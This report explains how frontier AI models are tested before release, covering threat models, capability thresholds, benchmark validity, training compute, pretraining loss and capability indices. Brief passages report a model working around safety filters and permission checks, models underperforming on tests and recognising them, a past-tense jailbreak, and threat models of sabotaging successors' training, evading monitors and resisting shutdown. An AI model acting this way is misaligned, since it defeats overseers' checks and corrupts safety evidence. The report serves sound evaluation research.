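# Measuring the capabilities and risks of advanced AI before release: the metrics and how reliable they are

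## What is measured before release, and what makes a measurement reliable

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The same model can write software, answer questions in virology and work through a long task as an agent, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Before release, its developer runs evaluations, which are planned tests that turn the model's behaviour on chosen tasks into a score or a finding. Governments and independent groups sometimes run their own. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce, notes that companies base release decisions partly on the results. It therefore matters whether results from the weeks before release still hold in the months after it.

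### Making and testing a frontier model

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. A language model learns to predict the next word, and whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant.

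Post-training turns the base model into a product, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. The reward can come from people's ratings of the answers or, in mathematics and code, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Either way, the reward captures only part of what the developer intends. Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason why developers struggle to predict what a finished model will do. Developers therefore have to find out by testing it.

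People use a released model as part of a larger system. The developer adds filters that block harmful requests or answers, and often a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step as an agent. Many models also do better when they use more computing power on an answer, so the same model can get different scores depending on how much it uses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out more generally that a frontier system's capabilities depend on context, prompting and the tools attached to it. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and it is incomplete if the tester reports only the model's name.

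Developers typically alternate between rounds of post-training and rounds of tests until the model meets their specification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes this process fairly fully. The company tests snapshots of the model from several points in training, then bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate and on the trend leading up to it. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens scores badly on it even if it could have answered correctly. However, several of the published scores on biological tasks come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic considers representative, rather than from the model that customers received.

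Models also need testing after release, because they can gain new abilities when a developer adds tools or makes fine-tuning available, or when outsiders publish a better agent framework. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a fuller approach that includes testing the model again after any such change.

### Capability, propensity and the strength of safeguards

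Capability is what a model can do when it tries and is well equipped, so testers remove obstacles and give it good tools. Propensity is what a model tends to do, and how often, in given circumstances. Testers measure it by putting the model in many situations and counting what it does. Safeguard strength is how well the protections hold when someone tries to get past them, so testers attack them.

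A propensity can matter even if the model rarely shows it. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A million outputs could still include almost a hundred such cases.

Propensity and safeguards partly overlap. When a developer trains a model to refuse to help criminals, the training is a safeguard, but a tester then observes a tendency to refuse, which is a propensity. In the example below, refusals count as propensity and the filter outside the model counts as the safeguard.

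Suppose, using invented figures, that a model without safeguards can complete one difficult step of a cyberattack in 60% of attempts. The model complies with 5% of malicious requests, and an outside filter misses 10% of the exchanges it should block. A single request then succeeds with probability 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 0.3%. An attacker who can send ten differently worded requests before losing the account has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰) of at least one success. With 500 requests, the chance is about 78% (1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰).

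The capability, propensity and safeguard are the same in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of more than twenty. Even this calculation makes the defences look stronger than they are, because it treats each request as independent. Once an attacker finds a wording that reliably defeats both the refusals and the filter, each further request succeeds 60% of the time. On the other hand, an attacker who completes one step still needs to complete the rest, and might have managed that step with a search engine. Estimating risk from test results therefore requires specifying who would attack, how, and with what other resources. AISI concludes that it cannot translate evaluation results into risk assessments without detailed modelling of this kind. Developers nevertheless often base their rules on capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for added safeguards or a halt.

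Anthropic's recent releases illustrate the difference between measuring a model and measuring a configuration in which it is released. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with some of those filters relaxed. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next generation (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Some measurements carry over from one configuration to the other. For the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour on Mythos and expected a similar level in Fable because the underlying model was the same. Results about the filters do not carry over, so testers have to obtain them on the configuration that people will use.

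### Who tests, and what they publish

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, but it also brought in outside evaluators and used their findings in its launch decision. One of them was METR, an independent research group, whose results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remained well short of replacing human AI researchers.

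Government institutes also test AI systems. AISI tests for misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, for effects on users and society, for the ability to act autonomously, and for the strength of safeguards. It can draw on national security expertise that a company lacks. It considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. Much of this testing is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

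The main published record is the system card, which accompanies a model's release and reports its capabilities, its safeguards and the tests behind the decision to release it. Anthropic also periodically issues risk reports that cover all its models and explain how threats, capabilities and protections fit together. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models during cybersecurity evaluations. Not every developer publishes this much detail, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the adoption of such documents as uneven.

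### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Graders also introduce variation, so *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats inter-rater reliability, the consistency of scoring between graders, as something evaluators need to establish.

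Construct validity is whether a test measures the thing it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal work on it to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. "Reasoning" in a language model is similarly hard to verify directly. Predictive validity is how well results before release match what people observe afterwards.

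A driving test can be reliable without being valid. It is reliable if two examiners in the same car reach the same verdict, and the learner gets that verdict again a week later. But if the route covers only a few quiet streets, and local instructors drill their pupils on every corner, a pass reflects memory of the route at least as much as driving skill. The test then lacks construct validity, even though the examiners still agree. Establishing predictive validity requires the later accident records of the people who passed, however carefully the test is run.

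Predictions of danger are hard to check once someone has acted on them. People who fail a driving test do not get a licence, so nobody learns how they would have driven. Similarly, when developers find a dangerous capability and restrict access to it, they cannot tell from the absence of an attack whether the safeguard worked or the test raised a false alarm.

A model's test score can likewise be reliable but wrong. Suppose a model can solve 60% of fresh problems of a certain kind, but 40% of a test's questions leaked into its training data and it answers those from memory. Its expected score is 0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 60% = 76%. Averaging ten runs of the test would reliably give a result close to 76%, which is 16 points higher than the model's success rate on fresh problems.

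*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) raises the possibility that averaging over enough separate benchmarks of mathematical reasoning would tend to cancel out the flaws of each. This works for flaws that differ from one benchmark to the next, but if questions from most of the benchmarks have leaked, those scores will be too high, and so will the average. The paper itself holds that evaluators need formal models from measurement theory, a branch of psychology, to connect scores to the ability behind them.

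Tests can also lack content validity, the component of construct validity that concerns whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of what is being measured. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities of concern under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis covers public benchmarks, and developers also have unpublished tests, so it overstates how little these capabilities are examined, but it describes fairly well what an outsider can check.

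### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the world. In other words, the tests have poor predictive validity. Tests err in both directions. They often overstate practical usefulness. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

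Tests can also understate what a model can do, so dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed until after release. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. After its release, people discovered that prompting it to reason step by step brought large and unexpected gains on many tasks, with no change to its weights.

One of the three main reasons the International AI Safety Report gives for the gap is that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are named for. For example, a model can often reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. As part of the same reason, the report notes that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse on tests than in other contexts. It says elsewhere that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

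A second reason is that benchmark scores alone are a poor guide to how models behave with real users. When researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. Another study examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting with models that had strong benchmark results, and still found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

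Testers cannot foresee all the ways people will use a model. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around a model's safety training. Chan stresses that users will make a far wider range of requests than any laboratory can try.

Better test design can help with shortcuts, and studies of real use can help with the gap between benchmarks and users. The variety of use is harder to deal with because, although one success proves that a model can do a task, a hundred failures may only mean that nobody has yet found the right prompt. The report's evidence ends in late 2025 and models have improved a lot since, but none of its reasons depends on models having a particular level of skill. The problem of variety probably grows as models improve, because there is more to foresee when a model can do more.

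Evaluators work to close the gap in roughly this order. They start from a feared harm and choose something measurable to stand for it, such as a single number for overall capability, the length of the tasks a model can finish, or its results on tests about biological weapons and hacking. They then try to get the model's best performance, check that the score measures what its name implies, and work out how much chance could have changed it and what rare failures the test could have missed. They can then try to predict behaviour after release, allowing for models that recognise a test or wrongly believe they are in one. Evaluators can check such predictions against records of real work, but mostly for earlier models, because the developer has to decide whether to release a new model before it has any such record.

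## From a feared harm to something that can be measured

A developer cannot let someone try to start a pandemic to see whether its model would help, so it has to run a safer test and infer the risk from the result. That inference starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen and what each person involved would have to do.

### Threat models and bottlenecks

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers individuals or small groups with modest resources who want to kill many people. It worries that a model could make novices as capable as experts at producing a known biological or chemical weapon. The company left out nuclear and radiological weapons because access to materials limits people seeking those weapons more than lack of knowledge does.

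Some steps in an attack are much harder than others, and evaluators call these bottlenecks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has four steps and that a novice would succeed at them 50%, 10%, 5% and 50% of the time. The chance of completing all four is 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50, or 0.125%. A model that made the first step certain would only double that chance, to 0.25%, while one that raised the third step from 5% to 50% would increase it tenfold, to 1.25%. If the third step is laboratory work, evaluators most need an indicator of laboratory skill, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for a capability they cannot measure directly. They might count how often novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help. For planning, the indicator might be an expert's mark for a written plan.

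The same reasoning applies when the model itself is the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes AI systems that AI companies use heavily in their own work and that could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. To do this, a system would need access to sensitive work, the skill to act unnoticed and some tendency to tamper. Evaluators can check the model's permissions, count how often a monitor misses sabotage they told the model to attempt, and record how often the model deceives people in varied situations.

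If a threat model leaves out a route to the harm, no test will cover that route. In its *Updated Review* of the February report's section on automated research, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before it could automate all of it. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

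The need for an indicator also affects which harms developers track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a harm. The harm must have a plausible route, and it must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must not have been possible with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for it. Capabilities that do not yet meet all five conditions, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, go on a list for further research. Anthropic similarly limits its tests of automated research to AI research for now, partly because other fields are harder to assess. This is sensible while methods are immature, but risks that are hard to test can be just as serious.

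### What each kind of assessment can rule out

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, published the technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* in April 2025. The report describes three common kinds of assessment, which differ in cost and in how much one must assume to trust a reassuring result.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. It uses mostly automated benchmarks and takes days. The developer can clear the new model if it is weaker across the board than one already judged safe without safeguards, or if it resembles an older model and will have the same safeguards. A model that beats all its predecessors is harder to clear this way. The Forum accepts a modest improvement if the model is still far from any dangerous level, but near such a level a small gain on a benchmark could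 correspond to a large gain in the dangerous capability.

The comparison can also miss abilities that the benchmarks do not cover, and any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. Small gains also add up. If a developer clears five successive models because each scores only 4 points above the one before, the fifth scores 20 points above the last model that anyone examined closely. Some developers guard against this by deciding in advance how large a rise in scores, or how much time, will trigger a fuller assessment.

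A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model has an ability that experts believe attackers lack. For a model near a threshold, the assessment takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if the results need investigation, and specialists must design the tasks and interpret the answers. If the model cannot supply an ability that the attack requires, the developer can argue that attackers could not carry out the attack even if the model had no safeguards. That argument fails if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck, or if someone later gives the model better tools. An attacker might also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, when neither would be enough alone.

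Modest help across many steps is also easy to miss. In the four-step example, a model that raised every success rate by half would multiply the chance of a complete attack by 1.5⁴, or about five. A test of any one step would show only a 50% improvement.

A threat simulation has people or models work through a large part of the attack, using safe substitutes for the dangerous elements. For example, some novices might attempt a series of laboratory tasks with the model, while others use ordinary online resources. The model's uplift is how much better the first group does than the second. If the uplift is small, the developer has grounds for calling the risk low without knowing which step is the bottleneck.

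However, a small trial can miss a real effect by chance, and a slightly different scenario might have gone better for the attackers. A simulation can also exaggerate the danger, because the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal that real attackers would have to find for themselves. Simulations are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically, to assess the risk from AI models in general, rather than for every release. Cost also affected Anthropic's trials of whether its models help people plan a biological attack. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives the result for an older model, Claude Opus 4, because the company did not repeat the trial.

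The Forum does not give detailed guidance on when a capability becomes worrying enough to require more safeguards. Developers decide that in their own frameworks.

### How the frameworks word their thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, and capability thresholds are among the elements they share. The wording changes fairly often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the ninth version since September 2023, took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current in early December. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

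OpenAI has two levels of threshold. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This wording comes from version 2 of the framework (April 2025). OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It still used the levels in September, when it placed its Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026).

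Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, and version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. Version 3.0 introduced a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in high-stakes contexts", in the words of AiNews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains*. If people who talk to a model move 8 points on a 100-point opinion scale, readers of the framework could disagree about whether that change is substantial and whether it still counts if it fades within a week. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework for leaving such matters to internal judgement with little outside accountability.

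The words "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially" do not correspond to any score. The baseline also matters. OpenAI's standard compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a trial whose control group uses today's internet, including today's AI tools, will probably understate the model's help by that standard. A threshold can also describe a stage later than the point where danger begins. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and points out that it requires automation, although models might greatly strengthen human hackers well before that.

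Putting a number in a threshold helps, but the threshold can still be ambiguous. One way for a model to reach Anthropic's threshold for AI research is through a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic had to clarify in April 2026 that it meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity, since doubling productivity need not double progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, so capability grows as if computing power had risen ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

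The threshold also applies if Anthropic only expects the doubling. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 the company determined it had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. Because the threshold also covers expected progress, tests of that model could not have settled the question on their own.

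### One chain from harm to pass mark

Anthropic's trial of help with biological weapons contains every link between a harm and a number. Each link depends on an assumption.

| Link | In this trial | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An individual or small group kills many people with a known biological weapon | Such people exist and would turn to a model for help |
| Threat model | Lack of expertise holds novices back | A model's advice can replace an expert's practical skill |
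| Threshold | The model "significantly" helps people with basic technical backgrounds | Help below this level adds little risk |
| Proxy task | Participants have two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon, and specialists mark it | A better plan on paper means a better chance of success, and participants resemble real attackers |
| Pass mark | Plans made with the model score 2.8 times as high as the control group's | A ratio of 2.8 on this marking scheme amounts to significant help |

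The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, and its plans scored 25% on average. The pass mark was 2.8 times that, or 70%. Participants with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times the control score, and all of them made critical errors. Their score was below the pass mark, but Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way. The resulting range, 50% to 76%, includes the pass mark even before allowing for uncertainty in the control group's score.

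The ratio also depends on the control group's score. If that group had scored 20%, the same 63% would have given a ratio of 3.15, which is above the threshold. With a control score of 40%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 2.5, so no model could have exceeded the threshold. As freely available tools improve and raise the control group's score, a fixed ratio can become harder to reach even though attackers are more capable than before.

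Anthropic still gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards because, given all the evidence, it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. It acknowledges significant uncertainty about the actual risk, since it does not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much practical skill matters, and its tests use substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

### How well benchmarks support their names

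Whether a proxy task adequately represents a threshold is a question of construct validity. The largest review of construct validity in published benchmarks is *Measuring what Matters*, which Bean and colleagues published in November 2025. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They looked at what each benchmark claimed to measure and how its makers chose the tasks and scored the answers.

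About half of the benchmarks lacked a clear definition of the abstract quality they were meant to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, meaning that their makers used tasks that were easy to obtain rather than ones that represent the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods, readers can't tell whether a small lead is more than luck.

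These figures show weak justification for the benchmarks, but they don't prove that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. They also leave out developers' private tests. The findings are most relevant to relative capability assessments, which depend heavily on public benchmarks. The Forum concedes that developers often do too little to check benchmark validity.

### Are thresholds arbitrary?

A pass mark depends on so many assumptions linking it to the harm that it can fairly be called arbitrary. Nothing in the world changes when a ratio rises from 2.7 to 2.8. The main defence of a pass mark is that setting it beforehand makes it harder for people to interpret the results the way they would like.

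Suppose a model is borderline, so that each of five independent tests has a 50% chance of scoring below its threshold. A developer that can decide afterwards which test counts will find at least one reassuring result 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If it named a single test beforehand, it will get a reassuring result 50% of the time. If it promised to add safeguards whenever any of the five tests exceeds its threshold, it will avoid them only 3% of the time. The thresholds are equally arbitrary in all three cases, but committing to a rule beforehand leaves the developer much less room to choose its answer.

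The Forum recognises this benefit of preregistration, in which testers write down their methods and scoring rules before they begin. It also warns that testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it, so keeping to the plan can mean keeping a bad test. Publishing the results from both the original and the revised plan would solve much of this problem.

The defence works only for rules that are specific and stay in place. In its policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two thresholds that the company had revised since February.

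Even with a numerical mark, the decision may still depend on judgement. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of AI research tasks, above the mark of 0.6, so Anthropic could no longer use that test to rule out that the model equalled an entry-level researcher. Anthropic still judged that the model had not met its threshold for automated research. Among other evidence, it cited a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model would probably be able to replace such a researcher within three months. Both this judgement and the decision to protect Opus 4 more strongly than its trial result required may well have been correct. But a developer needs stronger justification for setting aside a mark when doing so avoids safeguards than when it adds them.

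## Single numbers for overall capability: computing power, pretraining loss and combined indices

Developers and lawmakers also use numbers that show roughly how capable a model is overall and cost much less to obtain than trials with human participants. Before a training run begins, the developer knows how much computing power it will use. When pretraining ends, the developer can measure the pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts unseen text. After running the finished model on some benchmarks, the developer can combine the results into a capability index.

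### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight for every token in the training data, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵, operations. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but outsiders find that part harder to estimate because it depends on how much text the model produces during this stage.

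The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Compute is a suitable legal threshold because a developer can calculate it in advance and a regulator can compare the figure with the size of the developer's data centres. When training methods stay the same, compute also gives a fairly accurate forecast of how much better a larger model will be at predicting text.

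But as methods improve, a developer can get the same capability from fewer operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another Anthropic co-founder clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

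Suppose training efficiency triples every year, as in the worked example in Anthropic's policy. After two years, 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that once would have taken 9 × 10²⁶, and a developer could match an old 10²⁶ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A fixed compute threshold would then exempt much more capable models than lawmakers intended. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then also cover inefficiently trained models that can do very little. backslashN argues that these efficiency gains also undermine proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train such models.

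Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses to answer. It does not reflect what the training data contained, so a small model trained mainly on virology would be far below any legal compute threshold.

### How to calculate pretraining loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gave "really" 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 20%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, 1.54, is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 4.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. If it had given "chocolate" 40% instead,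 the loss would have been 1.30 and the perplexity 3.7.

Testers run this calculation on text kept out of the training data. Predicting such text well requires grammar, factual knowledge and, for code, some understanding of what a program does. This helps explain why loss tends to fall as models become more useful. Nobody has to decide which tasks matter or write an answer key. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

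### OpenAI's proposal and the sudden fall in loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "common limits" based on perplexity, which is calculated from loss, and other measurements (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Based on recent progress, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not yet be testing for them. That possibility is the best argument for a general measure, because tests built from threat models cover only the harms that someone has thought of.

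To support the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows two straight lines fitted to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. However, the steeper line covers less than a year of models.

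Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. He adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. That change came in 2024, so it could distort the flat part of the graph but could not easily explain a break in 2026. The training data is a likelier source of error. If OpenAI's newer models trained on more code resembling OpenAI's own, their loss would fall faster on this sample than on other text. OpenAI could check this by measuring the same 13 models on several kinds of text.

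The fall could also be real but partly a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research almost at once. If so, extending the steep line into 2027 would probably exaggerate how fast loss will fall.

Capability indices do not show the same break. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use several output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas most benchmarks let a model write out its reasoning before answering. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

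Comparing one company's loss with another's is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If the first model's tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second's divides it into 130, the first model's loss per token is 0.90 and the second's is 0.69, which is already inside the range that concerns Pachocki. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the companies would still need to use the same text. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, and only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

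### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

Kaplan's main objection to a limit on loss is that loss does not include the effects of reinforcement learning. He cites OpenAI's models as evidence, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports their losses and index scores. The table adds scores and uncertainty intervals from *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI.

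| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.2 scores 152.

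Kaplan also objects that a developer could shift its loss by changing how it organises training or formats the test. He adds that a limit could push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

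In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used reasoning models with downloadable weights to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among models with the same loss, index scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, such a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

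These objections apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements. Still, they show that a high loss provides little reassurance. Kaplan regards loss as a rough lower bound on capability but not an upper bound, so a low loss is a reason to expect a strong model, but a high loss doesn't show that a model is weak. Faisal reports that Kaplan would rather combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

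### Combining benchmarks into an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a set of methods that psychologists developed for exams. Its formula for the score *p* that a model should get on a benchmark is

p = logistic(a × (C − D)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives an example with a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the models are 3 units apart.

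Benchmarks and models share one scale, so a model can be placed on it without taking every benchmark. Suppose results from many other models have already placed three benchmarks at difficulties 1, 3 and 4, with slopes 1, 1 and 2. Model A took only the easiest benchmark and scored 88%, which puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, at a capability of 3. Model B took only the two harder ones. It scored 73% on the benchmark with difficulty 3, which puts it 1 unit higher, at 4, and 50% on the benchmark with difficulty 4, which also gives 4. B is therefore 1 unit more capable than A, although they had no benchmark in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, including about 95% for B on the easiest benchmark and 12% for A on the hardest.

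Real results never agree this neatly, so the software looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores together. The fit depends on having enough models that were tested on several of the benchmarks. It also becomes less reliable when models score close to 100%. With a slope of 1, the step from 97% to 98% corresponds to 0.42 units, about as much as the step from 50% to 60%. A few wrong entries in an answer key can then shift a model's index as much as a substantial improvement would, so harder benchmarks must be added regularly as models improve.

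Epoch AI publishes intervals that show some of this uncertainty. In a table that ends in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro leads with 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4), and GPT-5.2 has 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). These intervals overlap so much that the index gives little reason to call either model stronger. The interval for the original GPT-4 is 18 points wide.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Lewis notes that Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, after changing the scale, at 150. A model with 150 points is therefore not 15% more capable than one with 130, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

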